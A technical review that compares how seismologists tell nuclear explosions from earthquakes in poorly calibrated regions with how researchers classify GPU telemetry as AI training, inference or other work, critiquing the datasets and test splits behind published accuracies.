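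A larger study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *Regional discrimination of NTS (Nevada Test Site) explosions and western US earthquakes*, tested twelve discriminants on 330 explosions and 130 earthquakes. Even the best combination of discriminants at each station misclassified 4–20% of explosions and 4–27% of earthquakes. Waves from some of the earthquakes travelled as far as 1,300 kilometres to the stations, while waves from the explosions travelled only 200 to 400 kilometres, so differences in the path could account for some of the errors.

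In *Phase and Spectral Ratio Discrimination Between NTS Earthquakes and Explosions*, Walter, Mayeda and Patton (1995) avoided most of that problem by choosing events close together. They compared 130 nuclear explosions and one very large chemical explosion with 50 earthquakes. The same two stations recorded all the events over nearly the same paths, so no path correction was needed. At 6–8 Hz, the Pn/Lg ratio separated all but the shallowest earthquakes from the explosions.

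Walter and colleagues later calculated an equal error rate of about 2.5% for this ratio, or roughly one earthquake in 50, so a few more unusual events could change the rate considerably. But the rule also worked on earthquakes that were not used to set it. In January 1999, a new sequence at Frenchman Flat, on the test site, included four earthquakes above magnitude 3.5, and their ratios all fell among those of the earlier earthquakes.

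In Nevada the errors depended on the rock around the bomb. Many of the explosions were in porous rock above the water table, where the pores held gas. Pg/Lg failed for explosions in rock with a lot of gas-filled pore space, while a spectral ratio of the Lg coda failed for those in rock with little. Adding the logarithms of these two ratios and Pn/Lg left only two errors, both very shallow earthquakes. The combination worked because each ratio compensated for weaknesses in the others, but nobody could have known which ones to combine without explosions in both kinds of rock.

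Hans Hartse and his colleagues at Los Alamos tried the same kinds of ratio in central Asia. *A Preliminary Study of Regional Seismic Discrimination in Central Asia* (Hartse, Taylor and colleagues, 1997) used more than 260 earthquakes and 26 nuclear explosions recorded at WMQ, a station in western China, and more than 120 earthquakes and five explosions recorded at AAK in Kyrgyzstan. The explosions came from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan and the Chinese site at Lop Nor.

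| Discriminant | Nevada | Central Asia |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency P/S ratio | Pn/Lg at 6–8 Hz separates all but the shallowest earthquakes | Most consistent discriminant, above 3–4 Hz |
| Spectral ratio of Lg | Works better than the same ratio for Pn or Pg | Fails |
| Spectral ratio of P waves | Works, but less well than for Lg | Works, but less consistently than P/S |

The spectral difference in the last row reversed between Nevada and Central Asia. For events below about magnitude 4.5 to 5, Taylor, Sherman and Denny found that earthquakes had more high-frequency energy than Nevada explosions. In an earlier conference paper, *Regional Seismic Discrimination in Central Asia With Emphasis on Western China*, Hartse, Taylor and colleagues found that P waves from the Kazakh and Chinese explosions were richer in high frequencies than those from earthquakes. An analyst who applied the Nevada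 rule to these P waves would tend to classify the explosions as earthquakes. The spectral ratio can be useful in both regions, but the analyst has to know which side of the threshold indicates an explosion.

Hartse and colleagues suggest that the source rock may explain why the Lg ratio fails in Asia. The Asian explosions were probably in hard rock below the water table, while most of the smaller Nevada explosions were in weaker rock above it. Walter, Mayeda and Patton argue that Nevada may differ from other regions more because of its unusual source rock than because of the path the waves travel. If so, MDAC can't fully solve the problem, because it corrects for the path and the size of an earthquake but has no term for how the rock around an explosion behaves.

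The two Asian test sites also differed from each other. The ratio of Rayleigh waves to Love waves, two kinds of surface wave, separated the Kazakh explosions from earthquakes but failed for the large Lop Nor explosions. Those explosions produced strong Love waves, perhaps because they released stress already present in the rock. But the Lop Nor recordings came from one station along one path, so the direction in which the source sent its waves might also explain the result.

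The central Asian study has weaker labels than the Nevada studies. Hartse and colleagues took the small events from a local Chinese catalogue and treated them all as earthquakes, though they acknowledged that a few might be mine blasts. They rated the discriminants only as good, fair or poor, so their results can't be compared directly with the Nevada error rates. At about 1,000 kilometres, an explosion needed an mb of nearly 5.0 before its high-frequency S waves rose above the noise. Comparing high-frequency P with low-frequency S let them include smaller explosions, but it also made several earthquakes from the Pamir mountains, probably very deep ones, look like explosions.

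High-frequency P/S ratios have been the most reliable discriminants across regions, and Walter, Dodge and colleagues found that they separate all six of North Korea's declared tests from nearby natural earthquakes. *Time Domain Regional Discriminants* argues that when seismologists find spectral discriminants by trial and error, they have to develop and check them again in each new area. It recommends features that depend directly on source depth, which should work anywhere. Its own evidence came from the western United States, where the start of the Pn wave had much the same shape for every explosion, and few earthquakes shared that shape.

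### A Nevada formula for Soviet tests

The clearest example of a calibration applied to the wrong region is the dispute over whether Soviet tests exceeded the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Both sides agreed that the events were nuclear explosions, so the dispute was about yield estimation rather than discrimination.

Seismologists estimate yield from body-wave magnitude with a formula of the form

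mb = a + b log₁₀ Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons. The slope b is about 0.75, and the constant a depends on the test site. The United States had declassified the yields of enough of its own explosions to fit the formula at Nevada, as Evernden and Marsh (1987) explain in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*. Analysts in the West had no such set of known yields for the Soviet sites.

The mantle under Nevada absorbs more of the P wave than the mantle under Semipalatinsk, the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. A bomb of the same size therefore produces a larger mb at Semipalatinsk. Seismologists put the difference in a at about 0.35 magnitude units, and found nearly the same value for the Soviet Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya. An analyst who uses the Nevada formula for a Soviet test without allowing for this overestimates its yield by a factor of

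10^(0.35 / 0.75) ≈ 2.9

A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would seem to be about 440 kilotons. Any test above about 51 kilotons, a third of the permitted size, would appear to break the treaty. An error of 0.1 magnitude units in the offset changes the estimated yield by about 36%. The National Research Council's formulas imply a larger offset of 0.58 for a one-kiloton explosion, so the size of the correction depends on which formulas an analyst compares and at what yield.

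Evernden and Marsh concluded that American analysts had not properly allowed for differences between the sites, and that this had led to false accusations of Soviet cheating. Marsh, a defence analyst at Argonne National Laboratory, and Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, were writing in a personal capacity. The issue was still open a year later, when the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, discussed Soviet compliance in its report on seismic verification.

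Seismologists could estimate the offset without official Soviet yields. They used Ms to estimate the yields of Soviet tests that had released little natural stress, because long-period surface waves are much less sensitive than body waves to attenuation in the mantle. They then fitted the mb formula for the Kazakh site to those yields. This method gave almost identical yields for the seven largest Soviet tests between 1976 and 1982, all close to the 150-kiloton limit. But the calculation was indirect, and a yield measured at the Soviet site would be a much stronger check.

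### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other take measurements at one of its nuclear explosions. The American explosion was Kearsarge, and the Soviet one followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. On site they used the hydrodynamic method, a shock-wave measurement that the treaty's protocol later allowed. A larger explosion sends out a faster shock wave, so analysts can calculate the yield from the wave's speed. The physicist F. K. Lamb describes the American version, CORRTEX, as the best technique then available for measuring the shock wave, though more intrusive than seismic methods.

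For the Soviet test, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated a seismic yield of 113 kilotons from surface and body waves. They used calibration curves drawn up before the experiment and therefore not fitted to this explosion. A separate analysis of P waves alone gave 112 kilotons. The Nevada formula, without correction for the offset of 0.35, would have given about 330 kilotons from the same P waves. Even a rough measurement in the ground could distinguish between 112 and 330 kilotons.

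One explosion could test the offset at one spot, but the correct value varies even within the Soviet site. Ringdal (1989) used NORSAR's recordings to compare seismic magnitudes with published Soviet yields, and found that mb related to yield differently in the north-eastern and south-western parts of the Shagan River testing area at Semipalatinsk. Another estimate put the difference at 0.07 magnitude units, enough to change a yield estimate by about 24%. Magnitudes based on Lg waves avoided much of this problem and could give very accurate yields when the signal was strong enough.

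The experiment was one part of a longer political process. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the negotiations of 1982 to 1990 produced new verification procedures and changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance. Soviet and Russian disclosures provided the broader evidence on yields. Seismic estimates for Semipalatinsk agree well with the total yields announced for each year from 1964 to 1989. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) reports that a newer formula for part of the site also fits the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s very well.

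## What was done in regions with no recorded explosions?

Most of the world has had earthquakes but no nuclear tests. A seismologist who starts monitoring such a region can soon learn what its earthquakes look like, but has no local explosions to set a threshold with. The seismologist can borrow a threshold from a region where tests took place, or correct the recordings for physical differences between regions and then pool them. A third option, which needs no explosion data, is to describe the local earthquakes statistically and flag any event that doesn't fit.

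### Borrowed thresholds and pooled explosions

The simplest option is to borrow explosion data from another region, but this would have failed badly between Nevada and central Asia, because the same spectral ratio is higher for explosions than for earthquakes in one region and lower in the other. Fisk, Gray and McCartor (1993), in *Applications of Generalized Likelihood Ratio Tests to Seismic Event Identification*, tested whether explosions at different sites resemble each other. They used 114 Soviet nuclear tests at seven sites, recorded at 11 stations inside the Soviet Union. They corrected the amplitudes for magnitude, distance and station effects, assuming that each type of wave weakens at the same rate everywhere in Eurasia. If explosion data transferred perfectly between sites, the corrected amplitudes on any two paths would have the same average and the same spread.

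Between 0.5 and 1 Hz, the averages were statistically indistinguishable in only 41% of tests for P waves and 53% for Lg. The spreads matched more often, in 78% of tests for P waves and 60% for Lg. The team did not yet have earthquake recordings from similar paths, so they couldn't tell whether the remaining differences were large enough to make a threshold unreliable. Using a separate attenuation value for every path would remove more of the bias, but analysts would then need a lot of data or prior knowledge about each new region. Fisk and colleagues warn that this could defeat the purpose of borrowing data from other regions.

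The same explosion can produce different Pn/Sn ratios at different stations. Two groups of seismometers in Norway, ARCES and NORESS, recorded three nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet test site in the Arctic. The ratios were considerably larger at NORESS, which is about twice as far from the test site as ARCES, apparently because Sn had weakened more than Pn along the longer path.

Path corrections such as MDAC are meant to remove this kind of effect so that analysts can pool explosions from several sites. Fisk, Bottone and McCartor gathered 267 regional recordings of 160 underground explosions, some nuclear and some chemical. The explosions included 99 nuclear tests in Nevada, 22 explosions at Semipalatinsk, six each at Novaya Zemlya and Lop Nor, and one in India. A threshold fitted to this pool would mostly reflect Nevada, where the rock around many of the bombs was unusually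 porous and dry.

Ford, Walter and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore modeled the explosion itself, which path corrections leave out. Their model describes a source's spectrum by its level at long periods, its corner frequency, and how steeply it falls at high frequencies. They relate these three numbers to the geology near the source and to how the explosion was contained. An analyst could then use a region's geology to predict how a test there would look, even if nobody has held one. The prediction is least certain for rock types in which nobody has recorded an explosion.

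### Flagging events that don't look like local earthquakes

Fisk, Gray and McCartor designed their outlier test for a station that has just started recording in an uncalibrated region. The test needs known events of only one kind, usually earthquakes. Its null hypothesis is that a new event comes from the same population as the N earthquakes already on record, and the alternative is that it doesn't. The statistic is a likelihood ratio:

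λ = L(all N + 1 events) / [L(N earthquakes) × L(new event)]

L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed discriminants are under the best-fitting distribution. The numerator uses one distribution for all the events, and the denominator allows a different one for the new event. If λ is small, treating the new event as another earthquake makes the data much less probable, so the test flags it.

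With a single, normally distributed discriminant, the test amounts to counting standard deviations. It is equivalent to a standard statistic called Hotelling's T²:

T² = N / (N + 1) × ((x − m) / s)²

Here x is the new event's value, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the earthquakes' values. A small λ corresponds to a large T². If analysts accept a false-alarm rate of 1% and have ten earthquakes, the test flags an event only if it lies more than about 3.4 standard deviations from the average. With a hundred earthquakes, the limit falls to about 2.6. The limit is therefore high in a newly monitored region and falls as more earthquakes are recorded.

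In practice, analysts combine several discriminants. Some of these have skewed distributions, and others are yes-or-no features, such as a sign that a mine fired its charges in sequence. The distribution of λ is then hard to derive, so Fisk and colleagues simulate it with a method called the parametric bootstrap:

1. Fit a distribution to the recorded earthquakes.
2. Draw N + 1 artificial earthquakes from it, and treat the last as the new event.
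3. Calculate λ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (500 in their examples).
5. Set the critical value so that the chosen share of these λ values, such as 1%, falls below it.

All the simulated events are earthquakes, so that share is the false-alarm rate. This estimate is accurate only if the fitted distribution resembles the real one. The team therefore checks each discriminant for skew and transforms it if necessary before running the test.

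The test flags events that don't appear to belong with the recorded earthquakes, but it doesn't show what they are. A flagged event could be an explosion, a quarry blast, a mine collapse, or an earthquake at a depth that the existing recordings don't cover. The false-alarm rate can't be used to estimate how many explosions the test would miss, because that depends on what local explosions look like.

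Fisk and colleagues also assume that nuclear tests are rare compared with ordinary events and that at least one discriminant works in that type of region. In a place with no earthquakes or mining, the test would flag every new event.

Researchers tested the method on two sets of recordings, using mine and quarry blasts in place of nuclear tests. One set came from Vogtland, on the Czech-German border, and the other combined earthquakes from Steigen in northern Norway with blasts from Russia's Kola Peninsula. They set the false-alarm rate at 2.5% and tested each earthquake against the others. For comparison, they also ran a conventional classifier that was given examples of both earthquakes and blasts.

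| Known events used | Vogtland blasts detected | Kola blasts detected | Vogtland earthquakes wrongly flagged | Steigen earthquakes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes only | 13 of 13 | 51 of 53 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 24 |
| Earthquakes and blasts | 13 of 13 | 52 of 53 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 24 |

The outlier test detected almost as many blasts as the classifier, with no blasts in its training data. But it flagged three of the Steigen earthquakes (12.5%), five times the target rate, though three events are too few to estimate the true rate reliably. The signals from the Norwegian earthquakes and Russian blasts also reached ARCES along different paths, which may have made them easier to separate.

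The test can also fail completely if the ordinary events vary too much. When the team used the Kola blasts as the known population, the test flagged none of the Steigen earthquakes, because the blasts' ratios were so scattered that the earthquakes fell within their range. An analyst monitoring a mining district could face the same problem.

Wrong labels are another weakness, because in a new region nobody may know what the first recorded events were. Fisk and colleagues deliberately put two blasts into each set of earthquakes. When they left the blasts in, the share of the other blasts that the test missed rose from zero to 18% (2 of 11) in Vogtland, and from 4% to 14% (7 of 51) in the Kola set. But the test could also detect the mislabelled events. In Vogtland, it flagged both blasts immediately, even though the team had chosen the two that most resembled earthquakes. In the Kola set, it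 flagged one, then the other after the team removed the first. The team expects the test to detect mislabelled events as long as they make up no more than about a fifth of the set.

By 1996, the team had extended the trial to nuclear explosions and to stations in China and the western United States. For each region, they used only local earthquakes to set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. The test flagged 209 of 229 explosions and blasts (91%) and two of 143 earthquakes (1.4%). In the worst region, it flagged 87% of the explosions.

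### How the International Data Centre screens events

The test-ban organisation's International Data Centre in Vienna looks for evidence that an event was not an explosion, and removes the event from one of its bulletins if it finds enough. Anderson and Selby (2012), in *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis*, set this out as a statistical test in which "explosion" is the null hypothesis. An event with ambiguous measurements therefore stays in the bulletin, whereas the outlier test would count it as an earthquake.

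The procedure runs automatically after analysts have reviewed the day's events. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, describe it and give the share of events that now falls into each category:

| Category | Rule | Typical share of events |
|---|---|---|
| Not considered | mb below 3.5 | 35% |
| Insufficient data | No screening score available | 19% |
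| Screened out | At least one score is positive | 32% |
| Not screened out | At least one score available, none positive | 14% |

The scores in use cover depth, the relation between mb and Ms, and underwater sound. The Centre reviewed about 36,000 events a year between 2012 and 2024, of which roughly 5,000 a year were "not screened out". Nearly all of these must be earthquakes or mine blasts, since a country would have to test constantly to produce more than a handful. Another 7,000 or so a year have too little data for any score. The method works best on large events. The Centre screens out about 45% of events between magnitude 3.5 and 4, and 95% of those above 6.

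A single positive score is enough to screen an event out, so one unreliable criterion could remove a real explosion. The Centre calculates and stores a P/S score but doesn't use it for screening, because the treaty's technical working group decided that doing so would make it more likely that an explosion was screened out. The earlier prototype centre did compare events with regional populations using Pn/Lg and Pn/Sn, according to *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC*. Walter and colleagues found that P/S ratios work well in North Korea, but the Centre needs a rule it can trust in regions where nobody has tested P/S ratios.

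### North Korea's tests and the mb:Ms line

The mb:Ms criterion is in effect a borrowed threshold, one line that the Centre applied to the whole world. In 2009 the line was

Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.2

An event counted as an earthquake if it was far enough above the line to allow for measurement error. North Korea's second nuclear test, on 25 May 2009, had an mb of 4.5 and an Ms of 3.6. At that mb, the line is at an Ms of about 3.4, so the explosion was on the earthquake side, and only the allowance for error kept it from being counted as an earthquake. The 2006 test had also come close to the line.

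One explanation was that the Ms measurement was wrong. Koch, in *Re-examination of Surface Wave Magnitude Estimates for the North Korean Event*, checked the 15 stations used for it. At one station, noise hid the surface wave. Among the others, nearly all the high values came from stations to the west and north-west, across the Eurasian platform. Koch found usable surface waves at seven more stations, all in the same direction. Including them raised the average Ms to 3.74. This better measurement made the explosion look even more like an earthquake, and with it the Centre might well have screened the event out. Koch couldn't determine whether the source or the path caused the high values.

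The line's slope was part of the problem. At mb 6, an event's Ms had to be within 0.7 units of its mb to reach the line, but at mb 4.5 it could be as much as 1.1 units lower, so a small explosion could more easily end up on the wrong side. Neil Selby and his colleagues at Britain's Blacknest seismology centre revised the criterion in 2012 and preferred a slope of 1, which makes the required difference between Ms and mb the same at every size. The 2006 and 2009 tests, which had exposed the old rule's weakness, helped to calibrate the new one, and Selby, Marshall and Bower's *Electronic Supplement to mb:Ms Event Screening Revisited* lists earlier studies of them among its data sources.

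Changing the slope was not enough, because analysts had also underestimated the error. Anderson and Selby propose the statistic

Z = (Ms − mb + 1.4) / √(0.15 + 0.1/n)

where n is the number of stations and −1.4 is the value of Ms − mb expected for an explosion. A large Z is evidence against an explosion. The term 0.1/n represents noise at individual stations, which averages out as stations are added. The 0.15 represents errors in the model itself, such as an explosion in rock that produces unusually strong surface waves. Every station records the same explosion, so adding stations doesn't reduce this part.

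Anderson and Selby set up the test with the Centre's data from 2008 and applied it to the 2009 explosion. With 27 stations, Z is about 1.2. A real explosion would score at least that high 12% of the time, so the event stays on the list. The usual estimate of the error leaves out the 0.15 in the formula above, which raises Z to about 7.7 and makes the probability zero to the precision they give. With that estimate, the test rejected a real nuclear explosion even with the better slope, and having more stations made analysts more confident in the wrong answer.

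North Korea's six declared tests gave seismologists a set of known explosions in a region that had none before 2006. Some researchers claimed that the country had held an additional small test on 12 May 2010. *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea* locates that event 4 to 10 kilometres from the 2009 test and compares its P/S ratios with those of known explosions and earthquakes recorded at the same station in north-east China.

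### The Kara Sea event

Novaya Zemlya had recorded explosions, but they were the wrong size, and there were hardly any earthquakes to compare them with. This mattered on 16 August 1997, when seismometers detected a magnitude 3.5 event near the site. American officials suspected a secret nuclear test, and The Washington Times reported their suspicions later that month. Russia strongly denied that it had conducted a test.

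Ringdal (1997) and his NORSAR colleagues quickly placed the event under the Kara Sea, at least 100 kilometres from the test site, with an error ellipse extending about ten kilometres. According to *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (Arms Control Today, 1997), the American government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test, and even then the CIA had not decided whether the event was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, concluded that the monitoring systems had performed very well but that the American agencies could have done better.

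To identify the source, seismologists needed a station that had recorded both this event and earlier Novaya Zemlya explosions. They found one outside the treaty's network, at Kevo in northern Finland. Above a few hertz, the event's P/S ratio there was similar to those of earthquakes in the wider region and clearly different from those of the nuclear explosions, so Richards and Kim called it an earthquake.

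Ringdal (1998) was not convinced by the comparison between the Kara Sea event and past explosions at Novaya Zemlya, because NORSAR's recordings of past tests suggested that the P/S ratio there changes with the size of the explosion. Fisk, Gray and McCartor mention twelve explosions there with magnitudes near 5.7. An explosion that size produces a P wave with about 160 times the amplitude of one from a magnitude 3.5 event. If the ratio depends on size, the Kara Sea event might differ from those explosions only because it was smaller.

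NORSAR knew of only one confirmed earthquake near Novaya Zemlya, from August 1986, so nobody could have run an outlier test on local earthquakes. Schweitzer and Kennett (2002), in *Comparison of location procedures*, explain that the standard bulletins used too few stations to determine depth, which left open the possibility of an underwater explosion. Ringdal and Kremenetskaya (1999), in *Observed Characteristics of Regional Seismic Phases and Implications for P/S Discrimination*, considered the regional network outstanding at detecting and locating events but found small events very difficult to classify.

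A similar problem had come up with a magnitude 2.3 event on the test site's island on 31 December 1992. Fisk and colleagues compared it with three Novaya Zemlya explosions, Norwegian earthquakes and the Kola mine blasts, all recorded at ARCES. Its Pn/Sn ratios differed from those of the explosions and earthquakes in every frequency band, but were similar to those of the mine blasts. None of the comparison events was both small and from Novaya Zemlya, so the researchers couldn't separate the effects of source type, size and path.

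The evidence still favors an earthquake in 1997. The location makes a secret test unlikely, and the P/S measurements are also consistent with an earthquake. But the disagreement arose from missing calibration data rather than a weak signal, and new data were slow to accumulate because seismologists detected no further events in or near Novaya Zemlya until February 2002.

### Machine learning outside the home region

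A machine-learning classifier may learn to separate explosions from earthquakes using features specific to its training region, such as the distance to local quarries or the characteristics of a particular station's recordings. It would then do well on new events from that region and badly elsewhere, and only a test on held-out data from another region can reveal the problem.

*Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) tests classifiers trained in the Pacific Northwest of the United States on 245 events from a worldwide catalogue of unusual seismic events, using stations within 150 kilometres of each event. The labels are good because the catalogue accepts only events that someone has verified by other means, such as eyewitness reports or satellite images. Because these are surface events rather than explosions or earthquakes, the test can show whether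 a classifier recognises surface events abroad, but not how often it would mistake a foreign earthquake for an explosion.

The researchers also tested the classifiers on explosions recorded close to the source, to see whether distance caused errors. When they found systematic errors, they added more surface events and nearby explosions to the training data. This should make the classifiers more useful, but because the researchers used the test events to decide what to add, good results on those events no longer show how well the classifiers will work in a region nobody has examined.

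Another approach is to give a neural network physical measurements as well as the recordings, as in *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (2022). A P/S ratio is a natural choice because analysts can correct it for the path the seismic waves took, which they can't do for patterns that a network finds by itself. The small number of nuclear test sites also limits held-out tests. If an analyst leaves North Korea out of the training data, the test covers only six explosions, all in one area.

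### Making the missing explosions

Seismologists can also set off explosions themselves to get the data they lack. The Source Physics Experiments varied the depth and size of the charge, so seismologists can measure how each affects the waves. The Kara Sea dispute concerned one such effect, whether P/S ratios depend on the size of the explosion.

The explosion at Rock Valley in Nevada, which was still being planned in 2025, would occur at the same place and depth as shallow earthquakes there. Seismologists have almost never had such a pair to compare, because earthquakes are usually much deeper than any bomb. The comparison would show whether discriminants can distinguish explosions from earthquakes at the same depth in one kind of rock. A region with different rock would still need its own explosion or a model like the one Ford and colleagues are developing.

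## What labelled workload data exist, and how well do classifiers trained on them perform?

Labelled computing workloads are much easier to make than labelled nuclear explosions. Researchers choose a program and record a chip while it runs the program, so they know what the chip was doing without inferring it from the recording. Nearly every label in this field comes from the equivalent of a seismic calibration shot. Two studies from 2026 used such recordings to separate training from other work, and both report accuracies of 97–98%. But each of their recordings covers at most one server, and the researchers chose all the workloads.

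### MIT's labelled training jobs

An early public dataset came from TX-Gaia, a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with two NVIDIA V100 GPUs in each GPU server. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, describe 3,430 jobs that they ran and labelled by hand. GPU telemetry included seven readings taken about nine times a second, among them utilisation, memory use, temperature and power. Each job is labelled with one of 26 neural networks, most of them for images. The only language models are BERT and DistilBERT, which are tiny by current standards.

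All of these were training jobs, so a classifier can't learn from the labels to separate training from inference. The challenge was to identify from 60 seconds of telemetry which network a GPU was training. The best classifier was right for 93% of test recordings from the middle of a job, but only 83% of those from the start. Tang and colleagues suggest that the first minute is less informative because all the networks load and prepare their data in much the same way.

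The labelled jobs make up about 2 gigabytes of a collection of more than 2 terabytes. The wider collection includes jobs that the cluster's users ran for their own purposes. Some of those were inference, but they aren't labelled, so an outsider would have to guess which ones.

### Nine GPU models, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari built their dataset specifically for detecting training. They made 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. The largest systems were eight-GPU servers. The runs total about 117 GPU-hours.

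| Class | Runs | Workloads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image and language models, fine-tuning, and training spread over several GPUs |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training altered to look like something else |
| Inference | 352 | 264 runs of language models, 49 of image classifiers, 39 of speech and other models |
| Other | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, graphics and video, idle GPUs |

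They cut each run into 30-second windows and calculate 166 features for each, such as the average power, how much it varies, and how closely each reading resembles the one a few seconds earlier. The classifier is a random forest, in which 400 decision trees each vote on the answer.

The version proposed for deployment has two stages. One forest uses all the features to detect whether the chip is doing AI work. If it is, a second forest classifies the work as training or inference, without using the absolute levels of power, memory use or clock speed. A forest that used those levels might associate a certain wattage with training on one chip, and then misclassify work on a chip with a different power limit.

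Rahman and Tajdari report an accuracy of 98.2% in classifying windows as training or not, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Always answering "training" would be right for 62% of the runs. Window length matters little, as five-second windows give almost the same accuracy.

No single measurement would classify workloads as well as the forest does. Arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a chip makes for each byte it moves to or from memory, is a common way to characterise a workload. Rahman and Tajdari measured 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 of them had arithmetic intensities within the range for training. Prefill could match training almost exactly. Logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, reached just 89.8% with all 166 features. The forest does better because it can use combinations of features. The Nevada seismologists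 similarly needed several ratios to cover explosions in different kinds of rock.

Rahman and Tajdari present the 98.2% as a result for undisguised work, but it covers 1,396 runs, and only 983 of their runs were undisguised, so at least 413 disguised runs must be included. These could have raised or lowered the figure. The forest learned from other runs that used the same disguises, which makes the disguised runs easier to recognise. But learning from training runs that resemble inference could also make it more likely to flag real inference as training.

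Rahman and Tajdari also report 100% accuracy on new, undisguised runs when the forest was trained on data from the same GPU model. This is hard to reconcile with the false-alarm rate, because false alarms can only come from inference or other non-training work, none of which they disguised. Perhaps they calculated one figure over whole runs and the other over windows.

The clearest result for ordinary work comes from a separate test that left out one ordinary workload at a time and used no disguised runs. Accuracy on the omitted workload averaged 97.6%.

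A false-alarm rate of 3.06% would be a problem for a monitor that runs all day. A day has 2,880 30-second windows, so a GPU that never trains anything would set off about 88 false alarms a day if they were spread evenly. In practice, they would probably cluster in a few kinds of work that resemble training. The collection doesn't show which kinds those would be at a real data centre, because it leaves out some common ones. Rahman and Tajdari list inference for many users at once, data processing and predictive analytics among the gaps.

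They also checked the telemetry against an independent measurement, comparing the GPU power reported on one desktop computer with readings from a smart plug at the wall. Across 13 ordinary workloads, including an idle baseline, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the GPU reported, and the correlation was 0.90. Telemetry from an honest operator therefore seems to measure power fairly well, at least on that machine.

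### A current probe on one GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work from the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200, and released all of them. They ran 17 openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters each, in four settings: inference, full fine-tuning, fine-tuning of a small add-on (LoRA), and training that processes several small batches before each update. They also ran 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, matrix multiplication and an idle chip. They recorded each case ten times, giving 510 traces of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other work.

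Their classifier is also a two-stage random forest, but it uses 30 features of the current's shape and frequency content, none of which depends on the absolute size of the signal. It classified 97% of the traces correctly when tested on language models that were not in its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

A classifier can have high accuracy if it does well on the largest class, even if it does badly on a small one. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore also report an average score that weights the three classes equally. This score is 0.955 out of 1, slightly below the accuracy of 0.966 in the same test, which suggests that errors were somewhat more common in the smaller classes.

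Most of the ten million samples a second are unnecessary, because nearly all the useful signal from AI work lies below 20,000 cycles a second. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate to 38,000 a second, accuracy fell only to 94.6%, although it was lower (92.1%) at 76,000 a second.

For full fine-tuning, Gargiulo and Kulp used the same batch size and text length as for inference on the same model, so the classifier could not use either to tell fine-tuning from inference.

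But this control also makes the inference class unusual, because all 170 inference traces consist of forward passes like those in prefill, with no decode. The 97% therefore doesn't measure how often the classifier would mistake a working chatbot for training. Decode might be easy to recognise, since it resembles training less than prefill does, but nobody can tell from these traces, because a forest's output is hard to predict for a kind of signal it wasn't trained on.

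The training class is also easier to identify than it might be, because Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training trace contained at least one complete optimiser update, the step they found most recognisable. For three models, they reduced the number of batches between updates so that a full cycle would fit into five seconds. A large training run with longer gaps between updates could produce five-second traces that contain no update.

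### Why the test must keep related recordings together

A dataset can contain far more recordings than independent cases. The MIT challenge has more than 18,000 recordings from 3,430 jobs, or about five per job, because each GPU has its own recording. GPUs working on the same job run the same program at the same time, so their recordings are very similar. Tang and colleagues used 80% of the recordings for training and 20% for testing, and describe no rule for keeping recordings from the same job in the same set.

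If they split the recordings at random, nearly every test recording had a close relative in the training set. For a job with five recordings, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is

1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8%

A classifier could then score well by memorising jobs, so the 93% may be too high as an estimate for new ones.

Rahman and Tajdari avoid this by never splitting a run between training and test data. This matters because they start a new 30-second window every 15 seconds, so each of their 26,496 windows (about 19 per run) shares half its readings with the next. But other runs of the same program can still be in the training data. Leaving out a whole workload removes those too, so the 97.6% from that test is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar programs.

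Gargiulo and Kulp hold out all 40 recordings of a language model at once. Grouping by run would have achieved little, because nine other recordings of the same model doing the same task would have remained in the training set. Some similarity between the training and test sets remains because three of the 17 models are different sizes of Qwen3, and the forest may have been trained on one and tested on another.

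Grouping also changes how much confidence the results deserve, because Gargiulo and Kulp have only 17 cases for judging how the classifier handles a new language model. The ten repetitions show that the signal is consistent between runs, but they can't show what an eighteenth model's signal would look like. Every trace also came from one GPU and one probe, so no split of the data can measure the errors on another GPU.

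### Recordings made for power engineers

Other researchers record AI workloads because data centres put a sudden and uneven load on the electricity grid. They know what each chip was running, so their recordings could help to calibrate a classifier, although they don't test any themselves.

For *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), Vercellino, Willard and colleagues recorded power ten times a second on the Kestrel supercomputer at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. They ran standard benchmarks, so anyone with similar equipment can repeat the work. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a language model, and trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on up to 16 servers with four H100 GPUs each. They ran inference with Llama 3 70B on a single server. The power profiles are public.

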